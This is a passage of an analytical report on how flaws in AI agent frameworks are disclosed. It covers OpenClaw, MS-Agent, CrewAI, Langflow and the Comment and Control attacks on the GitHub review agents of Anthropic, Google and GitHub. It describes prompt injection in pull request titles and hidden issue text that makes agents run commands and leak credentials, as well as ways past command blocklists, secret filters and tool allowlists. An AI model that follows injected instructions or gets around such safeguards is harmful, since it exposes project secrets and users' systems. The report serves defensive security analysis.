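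OpenClaw's maintainers have responded to the volume of reports by asking more of the people who send them. In early February, they asked for steps to reproduce the flaw, an assessment of its impact and, if possible, a minimal demonstration. By the February 23 release, the list had grown to eight items, including advice on how to fix the flaw. The maintainers blamed "the volume of AI-generated scanner findings" and said they would give incomplete reports lower priority.

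OpenClaw's maintainers later added what they call an acceptance gate. For the fastest handling, a report must identify the exact file, function and lines, include a demonstration that works on the latest version, and tie the impact to one of OpenClaw's documented boundaries. The reporter must also explain why none of the exclusions apply. Maintainers may close reports that don't meet these requirements, and may close later or weaker duplicates in favor of the earliest good report.

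OpenClaw's list of common false positives includes reports about files that don't exist and reports of missing signature checks on a type of Discord connection that OpenClaw doesn't have. Someone who had run the software would be unlikely to make these mistakes.

On the trust page, the maintainers argue that requiring a proposed fix filters out scanner noise and speeds up repairs. The requirement probably worked better against simple scanners than it will against capable models, which can write a patch and a scope statement as easily as a report. The demonstration is the more durable filter, because maintainers can run it and see whether it works. Asking for a fix may also delay the answer to a valid report from someone who understands the attack but doesn't know OpenClaw's code.

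OpenClaw has hundreds of advisories, so the lack of payment has evidently not discouraged people from reporting vulnerabilities. The advisories credit researchers, and for most of them that credit is probably the only reward. The boundary rule therefore affects what researchers look for as well as what maintainers accept.

### What a clear rule leaves unrecorded

The boundary rule lets researchers check a finding against a published list before writing it up, and lets the maintainers avoid arguing about whether a model should have been fooled. It also directs attention to flaws that the maintainers can fix and test. They can test the configuration guard, for instance, without a model. By July the maintainers were restating the rule in the advisories, as in GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026), which says operators and installed plugins remain trusted unless an attack crosses a separate boundary.

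Whether an attack crosses a security boundary depends on which boundaries the user has set up. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's machine without asking for approval, which the current documentation calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". It also leaves the sandbox off. If instructions on a web page cause an agent with these settings to delete its user's files, the attack may not cross any boundary, and OpenClaw could close the report without action. A report would have a better claim to an advisory if the user had turned on the sandbox and the same attack escaped it.

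OpenClaw restricts who can reach the agent. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that a regular installation accepts gateway connections only from the same machine, and that most chat channels send unknown people a pairing code instead of processing their messages. These defaults are sensible protection against strangers who message the bot directly, but they do much less against indirect injection.

The trust page describes a different default, in which OpenClaw denies commands that are not on an allowlist and asks the user for approval. Someone who relied on that page could reasonably believe this protection is on, although it is off according to the current documentation. A reporter could cite the CVE Program's rule on exploitable defaults to argue for a CVE despite OpenClaw's exclusion of prompt injection alone. The maintainers could reply that this behavior is by design under their published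 trust model.

The policy also excludes exposure to the public internet because the documentation warns against it. That is a fair way to assign blame, but such exposure is common. *ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw instances reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of them directly exploitable through known flaws.

Other records cover some of what the advisories omit. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collects security concerns from Reddit discussions and GitHub issues, including misconfigurations and failures in everyday use. MITRE (2026) has documented attacks on OpenClaw as case studies in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One involves a malicious skill that MITRE says does not need to break the system because it can "ask" the system to betray itself. OpenClaw rejects reports that show only a malicious plugin misusing privileges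 after an operator has installed it, and it could reject a report about such a skill for the same reason. The case study provides a public account of the attack, but it will not alert users the way an advisory does.

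## MS-Agent and CrewAI: disclosure through an outside coordinator

LangChain and OpenClaw publish rules for reports and reply to the people who send them, though they often reject the reports. Researchers who get no reply from a vendor, or a reply that covers half of what they reported, can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC passes reports to vendors, sets a publication date and can publish without the vendor's agreement. In March 2026 it published notes on two agent frameworks, MS-Agent and CrewAI, when neither had a complete fix.

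### What the coordinator does

CERT/CC first tries to verify a report and decides whether to take it on. It declines some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch. If the vendor stays silent, CERT/CC tries to warn companies whose products build on the affected software, sends a reminder, and publishes anyway. The vendor and the reporter usually see a draft one to two weeks before publication.

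The deadline applies whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. If the vendor disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC also posts the vendor's statement. CERT/CC is a CNA, so it can assign a CVE ID if no affected vendor is a CNA or if the vendor declines to assign one. A reporter can therefore seek an ID from CERT/CC if the project's maintainers won't request one through GitHub.

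CERT/CC has the final say over its own schedule and notes, but reporters can publish their findings at any time. LangChain's program on Intigriti requires reporters to get written consent before publishing.

### MS-Agent: no reply in 46 days

MS-Agent comes from ModelScope, a platform Alibaba set up for sharing AI models. MS-Agent's shell tool runs operating system commands. Itamar Yochpaz reported that text derived from a prompt could reach this tool and run as a command. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (VU#431821, 2026) describes the flaw.

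MS-Agent checks each command against a blocklist of patterns before running it. Crafted input could get past the default list. CERT/CC calls such filtering "inherently fragile" because an attacker can often write a command in a form the list doesn't cover. An agent asked to summarize a hostile document could run the attacker's commands with all the permissions of the MS-Agent process.

CERT/CC notified ModelScope on January 15, 2026, and published 46 days later, on Monday, March 2 (the 45th day was a Sunday). It had received no statement or patch, and it lists ModelScope's status as "unknown".

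CERT/CC advises people to use MS-Agent only where the content it reads is trusted, validated or sanitized, and to sandbox agents that can run shell commands or give them as few permissions as possible. Restricting the content rules out much of what people want an agent for, such as reading web pages or mail from strangers. Sandboxing is more practical because it limits the damage no matter what the model reads. CERT/CC also suggests replacing the blocklist with a strict allowlist, but only the maintainers, or users willing to edit the code, can do that.

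The public record did not depend on ModelScope's cooperation because CERT/CC itself assigned CVE-2026-2256 for versions up to 1.6.0rc1, as GCVE shows. GitHub published a reviewed advisory the same day, so Dependabot could alert users. OSV's *GHSA-4gc2-344q-r2rw* (2026) reproduces the advisory with a medium severity score of 6.5, based on low impact on confidentiality and integrity. That rating is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's warning that an attacker could run arbitrary commands and steal sensitive data. On March 3, CISA recorded that proof-of-concept code existed but recorded no active exploitation.

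LangChain might have rejected a similar report, because its draft threat model accepts a shell tool without validation. MS-Agent, however, had a check meant to stop unsafe commands, so users had some reason to rely on it. Under the current CVE rules, getting past an imperfect detection technique counts as a vulnerability if the technique is fundamentally ineffective, and CERT/CC came close to saying that blocklists are. It is a little perverse that a framework with a weak check gets a CVE while one that documents having no check may not.

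### CrewAI: four linked flaws

CrewAI is a framework for building groups of agents that work together. Yarden Porat of Cyata found four flaws in it, and CERT/CC notified CrewAI on January 5. CERT/CC published *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), VU#221883, on March 30, 84 days later. CERT/CC does not explain the longer wait, but its policy allows it to negotiate dates, and CrewAI had at least replied.

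Two of the flaws were in the Code Interpreter, a tool that runs Python code in a Docker container to isolate it from the rest of the machine. If Docker was unavailable, the tool switched to a weaker restricted environment that code could escape. It also failed to check properly that Docker was still running. The third flaw was in a tool that opened files without checking their location. The fourth was in a tool that fetched web addresses without checking where they led, which allowed server-side request forgery (SSRF), where an attacker makes a server contact internal systems. An attacker could exploit all four flaws together through direct or indirect prompt injection.

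| CVE | Flaw | CrewAI's position on March 30 | CrewAI's fix, as stated on May 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | Code can escape the fallback environment | Planned to block more Python modules | Removed the Code Interpreter |
| CVE-2026-2287 | Inadequate check that Docker is still running | Was considering an option to stop instead of falling back | Removed the Code Interpreter |
| CVE-2026-2285 | File loader doesn't check paths | No statement | Added a central check on file paths |
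| CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools don't check web addresses | No statement | Added a central check on web addresses |

CrewAI conceded that leaving a dangerous module off its blocklist was an "oversight". It also argued that its documentation covered the fallback and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. This resembles LangChain's argument about risky settings, but it is weaker here because a developer who enabled code execution had agreed to run code in a container, and CrewAI acknowledged that the "silent fallback" could provide less isolation than users expected.

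With no complete patch available, CERT/CC told users to remove or restrict the Code Interpreter, leave the code-execution setting off unless they absolutely needed it, limit untrusted input, and monitor Docker to prevent the fallback. Only the advice on untrusted input helps with the file and web-address flaws, which are in separate tools. SecurityWeek described all four flaws as dependent on the Code Interpreter, so some readers may have thought disabling it was enough.

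On May 20, CrewAI told CERT/CC that its current releases fixed all the reported vulnerabilities. CrewAI had planned to lengthen its blocklist but instead deleted the Code Interpreter, which is a more thorough fix, and it now directs users to external sandboxes. CERT/CC added CrewAI's statement near the end of its note but left "no complete patch is available" in the solutions section, so someone who reads only that section will think CrewAI is still unpatched.

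The new check on web addresses was also flawed. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting crewai package, versions [,1.14.0)* (2026) lists version 1.14.0 as the first without the original SSRF flaw. Rapid7 describes another SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-62240, in versions before 1.15.1, located in the function that CrewAI had named as its fix. The function checked once where an address led and then returned the address unchanged, so the tool could still contact an internal system. Current releases no longer contain the Code Interpreter's code, so it can't develop a similar problem, but users who want to run code must now choose and configure a sandbox themselves.

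### Langflow: an attack within 20 hours

Attackers can use a published advisory to develop an exploit. The maintainers of Langflow, an open-source visual tool for building agents, published a GitHub advisory for CVE-2026-33017 at 20:05 UTC on March 17, 2026. The security company Sysdig recorded the first attempted attack at 16:04 the next day (*CVE-2026-33017*, 2026) on its honeypots, which are machines left deliberately vulnerable to attract attackers. Sysdig found no public exploit code on GitHub at the time and concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, which identified the vulnerable part of the server and explained the mechanism.

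CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on March 25. Federal civilian agencies had until April 8 to deal with it, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

The flaw was unauthenticated code execution, not prompt injection. MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) explains that the server accepted workflow definitions containing Python code without a login and ran the code, so the attacker didn't need to influence a model. An exposed Langflow server is therefore a much easier target than MS-Agent, where the attacker has to get an agent to read hostile text. The 20 hours are good evidence of how closely attackers watch advisories, but little evidence of how soon anyone would exploit a prompt injection flaw.

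The maintainers' advisory listed version 1.9.0 as fixed before they had officially released it. The release notes for 1.8.2, the NVD and GitHub's database all indicated that 1.8.2 was safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) tested that version for the security company JFrog and found it still vulnerable. Their report, *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, recommended a development build in which the fix worked. The maintainers quickly corrected the list of affected versions after hearing from JFrog, but CISA's part of the CVE record, updated on May 21, still labels 1.8.2 as a patch.

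Version 1.9.0 came out on April 14, according to Penligent. That was four weeks after the advisory and six days after the deadline for federal agencies. The CVE record did not appear until March 20, about a day and a half after the first attempted attack.

Aviral Srivastava found CVE-2026-33017 while studying how the maintainers had fixed an earlier Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248. That fix secured one entry point but left the same class of flaw at another. Rapid7 lists a later flaw, CVE-2026-13448, at the second entry point in versions up to 1.10.1, where a blocklist missed several components that can run code. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports that CISA added a different Langflow code-injection flaw to its catalog in August.

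### Publishing before a fix

Coordinators and maintainers now have far more flaws to handle. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Six organizations, including GitHub, accounted for two-thirds of the increase. Records that list an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. These records are under 3% of the total, but the true share could be much larger because most records don't list any tool.

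Langflow is a strong argument for waiting to disclose, because its users spent four weeks without an official fixed release while attackers had a detailed description of the flaw. CERT/CC agrees that "gratuitously announcing vulnerabilities" may not serve public safety when there is no evidence of exploitation. Its 45-day deadline is also short by industry standards. Lbath and colleagues studied a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days, and found that the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors may take that long because they are allowed to, but even a cooperative vendor could miss CERT/CC's deadline.

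When a vendor never replies, there is less reason to delay publication, because nobody knows when the delay would end and users can't protect themselves against a flaw they haven't heard of. CERT/CC adds that, without responsible publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act. When a coordinator publishes a flaw, the vendor also can't settle the report privately, as some vendors have done by paying researchers for flaws in their agents without issuing a CVE.

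Secrecy also protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. When CERT/CC introduced the 45-day rule in 2000, a critic named Paller told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". AI tools strengthen that objection. Lbath and colleagues describe a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks of one another in October 2026, and that attackers tried to exploit before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

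The evidence is less clear on whether attackers in general have become faster. Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting attacks, cites figures showing that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Lbath and colleagues found no such trend in CISA's catalog. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay before listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The Langflow flaw was listed five days after its CVE record, although attacks began before the record existed. The catalog can therefore miss changes that happen within hours, and the study doesn't rule out that attacks are starting sooner.

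VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* normally gives vendors 120 days before disclosure but cuts this to seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, because by then secrecy mainly hides it from defenders.

For MS-Agent and CrewAI, publishing was the better choice. ModelScope had ignored CERT/CC for the full period, CrewAI had had almost twice as long, and users of both could reduce the risk without a patch by isolating the agent or turning off a tool. Langflow's maintainers had less reason to publish so much detail before releasing version 1.9.0. They could have told users to block access to the vulnerable feature and explained the mechanism later. Users needed the extra time, even though it might have been short because attackers can study open-source code.

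### The EU's reporting duty

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's summary, *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents by the same first two deadlines, with a final report due within a month.

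These reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not directly to the public. Manufacturers must report only when there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack, so they would not have to report a flaw like MS-Agent's, which has proof-of-concept code but no known attacks. They also don't have to report exploitation they already knew about before September 11, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

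Open-source stewards, organizations such as foundations that support open-source software without being its manufacturer, have no reporting duty until December 11, 2027. From then on, the duty will apply only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. For now, a company that sells an agent framework may have to report an attack within a day, while a foundation that supports a similar framework does not have to report it.

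## GitHub agents and bug bounties: paid reports without a CVE

CERT/CC can publish a flaw over a vendor's objections, but in a bug bounty the vendor pays the researcher and largely controls what happens next, including whether users hear about the flaw. Between November 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic, Google and GitHub each paid for a report that outsiders could make its coding agent leak secrets. When the researcher published the findings in April, none of the three had issued an advisory or a CVE ID.

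### Agents that hold secrets and read strangers' text

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a code repository. An outsider can trigger one by opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Many workflows need secrets, such as a key for a paid model or a token that allows changes to the repository. Maintainers store these secrets with GitHub, which supplies them when the workflow runs.

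An agent in such a workflow reads what the outsider wrote while it has access to both tools and secrets. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that a pull request's title could make Anthropic's review agent run an attacker's commands and post the project's credentials in its review. Guan then got comparable results with agents from Google and GitHub, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan published the work on April 15, 2026, as *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*. The name is a pun on "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. Here, GitHub itself carried both the instructions and the stolen data.

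Most indirect prompt injection depends on someone asking an agent to read the hostile page or email. These workflows start automatically, so the attacker only has to open an issue or a pull request. GitHub's Copilot Agent is a partial exception because a person must assign the issue to it. That person would have seen an innocent request, since the attacker's instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

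Not every project with such an agent is exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' copies of a repository. Guan says that projects that override this default exist "in the wild" but does not estimate how many. He demonstrated the attacks on test repositories and reports no victims.

### Three reports and three replies

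The exact dates in the table come from Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a summary of Guan's post. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) gives the month for three of the six dates, and all three match.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
| Open source | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reported | October 17, 2025 | October 29, 2025 | February 8, 2026 |
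| Severity | Critical (9.4) | No score reported | No score reported; first closed as "informative" |
| Payment | $100 on November 25, 2025 | $1,337 on January 20, 2026 | $500 on March 4, 2026 |
| Change | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | None confirmed |

Anthropic's agent checks pull requests for security flaws. Its code copied each pull request's title into the prompt without cleaning it and set no limits on which tools the agent could use. After Guan's first report, Anthropic asked whether the same technique could steal more sensitive data, such as access tokens. Guan showed that it could, and Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4.

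Anthropic told Guan that the action (GitHub's word for a reusable workflow component) "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", but it blocked the system command used in the demonstration. According to Lyons, Anthropic also updated the documentation to say that the action should be used only on trusted pull requests, and to recommend that a maintainer approve each workflow run for outside contributors. That advice is sound, but following it makes the action much less useful, because an automatic security review helps most with code from people the maintainers don't know.

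Guan told SecurityWeek, for *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that he thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different text. This is an informed opinion, since he did not attempt a full bypass of the fix. It is plausible because the agent lost only one command and kept its broad access to tools. A regression test that replayed the original attack would pass even if he is right.

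Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added "guardrail prompts" to the system prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged. This fix was weaker in one respect, because it still depends on the model following Google's instructions over the attacker's. Google paid $1,337, the largest of the three payments.

GitHub had the strongest defenses. Its agent filtered credentials out of the environment where commands run, scanned its work for secrets before publishing it, and restricted network connections. Guan got past all three. GitHub first closed his report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from the agent's code, which GitHub distributes only in minified (compressed and barely readable) form. The code contained a filter for the kind of credentials he had obtained, so GitHub had evidently meant to protect them.

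GitHub reopened the report and paid, but still called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation". It said that exposing secrets to other processes on the same machine was a known consequence of the design, and that it was "actively exploring" further restrictions. Black & White Path writes that GitHub deployed a fix, but GitHub's reply, as Guan quotes it, doesn't support this. Black & White Path may have assumed that the flaw was fixed because the report was marked resolved.

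### Users on old versions

Guan told Lyons that he knew "for sure" that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they might never learn that they were vulnerable or under attack. Pinning means telling a workflow to keep using one exact version of a component. Security guides often recommend it because it stops a compromised update from entering the project unnoticed. As a result, the users most likely to miss a fix released without an advisory are often those who follow this advice.

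The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that without a CVE, scanners will not flag a flaw and security teams have nothing to track. This is slightly overstated, since GitHub can issue alerts based on a reviewed advisory that has no CVE number, but these flaws had no advisory either.

Guan's argument is weaker for Copilot Agent, which runs on GitHub's own infrastructure. GitHub can fix it for everyone, so no user is stuck on an old version. The argument is a good one for Anthropic's and Google's actions, which people add to their own workflows. Even so, upgrading Anthropic's action would have done little more than block one command. Advice to remove tools and secrets that the agent doesn't need would have been the more valuable part of an advisory. Anthropic put its warning in the documentation instead, where a person who installed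 the action months earlier has little reason to look.

None of the companies answered Lyons's questions, so their reasons for staying silent have to be inferred from what they told Guan. Anthropic said it had never promised resistance to prompt injection, and GitHub said it already knew about the limitation. Guan gives their case some support when he writes that the injection "is not a bug" because the agent has to read titles and issues to do its job, which would leave no vulnerability for a CVE record to identify.

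Guan, though, objects to where the companies put the secrets. They gave the agents powerful tools and credentials in the same environment that handles strangers' text. That was a choice in ordinary software, so the CVE rule on exploitable defaults could apply. The report to Anthropic seems the clearest case for a record, because the company rated the flaw critical and changed code that other people run, and those people had to act to protect themselves. The report to Google is similar, but it is harder to say which version was fixed when the fix is a request to the model. The report to GitHub would be the best of the three by OpenClaw's standard, since the attack broke through actual security boundaries. But a public record would have helped Copilot's users least, because only GitHub could make the repair.

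### Two related flaws that received CVEs

Nine days after Guan's post, Google published a GitHub advisory for Gemini CLI, the command-line program that its action runs. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces it, with a severity score of 10.0. It covers two faults:

- When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, as it does in a workflow, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. If the folder came from an outsider's pull request, those settings could lead to code execution. Gemini CLI now requires the user to mark the folder as trusted first.
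- In a mode called "yolo", Gemini CLI ignored the detailed part of a user's tool allowlist. Someone who had allowed a single harmless command had in effect allowed every command, so a prompt injection could lead to code execution. Gemini CLI now enforces the allowlist in this mode.

Google warned that both fixes could break existing workflows. The action runs the latest Gemini CLI by default. Google also addressed the problem Guan had raised, telling users who had chosen a specific version to upgrade and review their settings.

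The CVE number took another two months. Google Cloud, which is a CNA, reserved CVE-2026-12537 on June 17 and published the record on June 24, according to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). The description covers only the first fault, the settings loaded from an untrusted folder. Readers have to follow the link to the advisory to learn about the allowlist and prompt injection. The score is 10.0 here too, under CVSS version 4. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also shows 7.8 under version 3.

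CVE-2026-54316 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally asks for permission before it fetches a web page. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that the agent treated all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models, as approved in advance. An attacker who had already injected text into the agent's context could use pages on that site to extract data without triggering a permission prompt, bypassing the user's own tool restrictions. The record classifies the flaw as an overly permissive allowlist (CWE-183) and scores it 6.0, or medium. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory to June 17, and GitHub, acting as the CNA, published the CVE record six days later.

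Google's advisory and CVE record both credit Elad Meged of Novee Security and other researchers, but not Guan's group, so neither number belongs to Comment and Control. Meged presented the Gemini CLI and Claude Code findings, and one on OpenAI's Codex, at the Black Hat security conference in August. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged attacked each vendor's agent in the vendor's own repository with the default configuration, which ruled out user misconfiguration as a defense.

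Anthropic had patched Claude Code's action twice before the flaw that received a CVE. Meged first bypassed its command checks, which let him run arbitrary code. After Anthropic removed the agent's command-line access, he extracted secrets through file-reading commands that Claude Code approved automatically. The Hugging Face flaw came third. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes Anthropic as issuing several patches before "ultimately" assigning CVE-2026-54316. Neither account gives a CVE number for the first two flaws, although the first was the most serious of the three. The one CVE record describes a medium-severity data leak and gives no sign of code execution.

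OpenAI's case is even less publicly documented. Codex worked in two passes that shared a folder, and an attacker could use the first pass to leave instructions that the second, more privileged pass would treat as trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and documented the instruction file as untrusted input. Underhill lists no CVE for it and reports the researchers' warning that organizations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Because those organizations copied a design, a package update would not fix their workflows.

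### Why these two were recordable

In both records, a specific control failed to do what users could reasonably expect. A malicious settings file could cause code to run before Gemini CLI's sandbox started, and Claude Code exempted one website from the restrictions a user had placed on the agent's tools. Engineers can test for either flaw without a model by giving the program a malicious settings file or a forbidden request and checking whether the program blocks it. Each flaw also has a first fixed version, which a scanner can compare with the installed version.

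Prompt injection plays a part in both cases. Google's advisory, though not its CVE record, lists it as a way to exploit the ignored allowlist. MITRE notes that reliably exploiting the Claude Code flaw required the ability to add untrusted content to the agent's context. The injection delivered the attack and the faulty control let it succeed, which is the same division that LangChain and OpenClaw use. The code of Anthropic's agent in Comment and Control placed no restriction on tools, so nobody could show that a restriction had been broken. The same oddity came up with MS-Agent, which got a CVE for a weak check when having no check might have meant no CVE.

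Neither severity nor the kind of weakness determined which flaws got a CVE. Anthropic rated the flaw without a CVE 9.4, while the one with a CVE scored 6.0. Witts says that Gemini CLI's attempt to keep secrets from the commands it ran failed because a process could read its parent process's secrets. GitHub had described nearly the same weakness in Copilot Agent as a known limitation. Google rated Meged's finding 10 and redesigned how Gemini CLI decides what to trust, while GitHub paid $500 and thanked Guan for starting "some great internal discussions".

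The difference in publicity may also have mattered. Google published its advisory in the week after Guan's post and the news coverage that followed. But Google doesn't mention either, and Meged's report alone could have led to the same advisory on the same day, so the timing is only weak evidence that publicity played a part.

### Disclosure policies at 264 vendors

The three companies that paid Guan are unusual in having any rules about AI flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that build AI products, drawn from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner. They searched for disclosure policies in websites' security contact files, on bounty platforms and on the web. They found documents for 168 companies and nothing for the other 96, or 36%. About 40% of the 264 ran a bounty program, 16% accepted reports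 without paying for them, and the rest offered only an email address or similar contact.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text in these policies into 422 passages and sorted them by subject. To check the method, two researchers independently labelled 100 passages and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The team also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

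Piao and colleagues place the companies in three groups:

| Profile | Companies | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Explains which AI reports the company wants and how to send them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accepts reports but does not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Rejects AI reports, or does not exist |

The last group's name is a little misleading. Of its 103 companies, 96 have no reporting channel, so very few can have considered AI reports and refused them. Most had not written a policy. Even where a policy doesn't mention AI, a researcher who used prompt injection to steal a token could report the theft as an ordinary security flaw.

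According to the study, prompt injection was in scope in ten of the 14 mentions, or 71%. Had two of those ten gone the other way, the share would have been 57%. The ten mentions represent at most ten of the 264 companies, or about 4%. Nearly all the companies had no stated position on prompt injection, so the 71% is not the share of AI companies that accept reports of it.

Policies almost always accepted flaws they described by result, such as reaching another customer's data or acting without authorization. Jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, was in scope in only three of 11 mentions. The acceptance rate for prompt injection fell between the two, probably because the term covers both an agent that leaks a password and a chatbot that says something rude.

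### What the programs will pay for

In the proactive group, Piao and colleagues single out nine "active supporters" with especially detailed rules, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The three Comment and Control reports therefore went to vendors with some of the most welcoming policies in the industry. All three reports earned a payment but none led to an advisory, so how well a policy treats researchers is a poor guide to whether users will be told about a vulnerability.

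The quotations in the study date from August 2025 or earlier, and the companies revise their rules often, but the quotations show which AI reports each company would accept shortly before Guan's first report. Google ran a separate program for abuse, reasoning that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". It turned down jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That objection didn't apply to Guan's report, since the attacker was a stranger and the stolen key belonged to the project. Microsoft published a table of severity ratings for AI flaws and changed its AI rules more often than any other company, mainly to adjust how it judged reports and how much it paid for them. Anthropic said it actively sought reports on the safety of its models. GitHub excluded some AI issues because it accepted "the low risk as a security/usability trade-off", and it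 later told Guan something similar.

Eight companies in the study also rejected reports for lack of measurable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the result was not reproducible. OpenAI and one other company excluded problems they could not patch. Such a rule helps bounty teams close tickets, but it also excludes the flaws users most need to be warned about, because waiting for a fix won't protect them.

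OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires prompt injection reports to be reproducible, which is reasonable because staff can't check a fix for a fault they never saw. But reproducibility measures convenience for the defender more than danger to the victim. A program that required an injection to succeed in half of all attempts would reject one that worked once in fifty, even though that rate is enough for an attacker with many targets. GitHub's first response to Guan shows the same difficulty. Its staff could not reproduce the attack, and evidence from the code changed their minds. A program could reasonably accept either a high success rate or a demonstrated fault in the software around the model as proof.

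Bounty amounts can't replace severity scores. Piao and colleagues found 33 programs with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty priced AI flaws like any others, nine paid more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None of these schemes easily explains why Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it scored at 9.4. The score may have reflected what an attacker could steal, and the payment Anthropic's view that the action was never meant for untrusted pull requests, but Anthropic has not said so.

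### How a paid report stays private

In a bug bounty program, a researcher sends a report, the vendor's staff confirm it, and the vendor pays and closes the ticket. The ticket can close without a CVE ID or an advisory, because requesting one and writing the other are separate tasks, often for different people. After payment, the vendor has little to gain from publicity, and the researcher has less reason to press for it.

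In the study by Piao and colleagues, 56% of the policies that mentioned AI had a section of guidelines on disclosure, as did 50% of the others. A researcher who reports a flaw to a company without one may not know whether accepting a bounty rules out publishing, or for how long. Guan published 180 days after his report to Anthropic and 42 days after GitHub paid him. CERT/CC normally allows a vendor 45 days from first contact before publishing.

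Reports made to paid bounty programs can still be published. Google's April advisory credits researchers who reported through its Vulnerability Rewards Program, which had paid Guan's group in January. huntr is both a bounty platform and a CNA, so it can confirm a report and create the public record itself, as it did for the GraphCypherQAChain flaws in LangChain. OpenClaw publishes advisories without paying bounties, while LangChain's program is also unpaid but restricts what researchers may say.

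Once a flaw is public, the CVE rules let anyone request a CVE ID and appeal if the vendor's CNA refuses or doesn't answer. This option was available for Comment and Control from April 15, but no ID had appeared by the time the news coverage came out. A researcher who has already been paid, credited and quoted in the press would have little reason to do the extra paperwork, and the users who would benefit don't know to ask.

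Even without a perfect patch, users of Anthropic's and Google's actions could have protected themselves by limiting the agent's tools, withholding secrets or requiring a maintainer's approval. An advisory could have told them this without describing the attack. There is still a reasonable case for keeping some of these reports quiet. Langflow's users were harmed by an advisory that detailed a flaw before they had a fixed release, and none of the changes made after Comment and Control removed the underlying problem. But secrecy was unlikely to last. By early June, Microsoft (2026) had reported that another Anthropic component, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose workflow secrets when it processed untrusted content from GitHub, and Meged was working on the same product.

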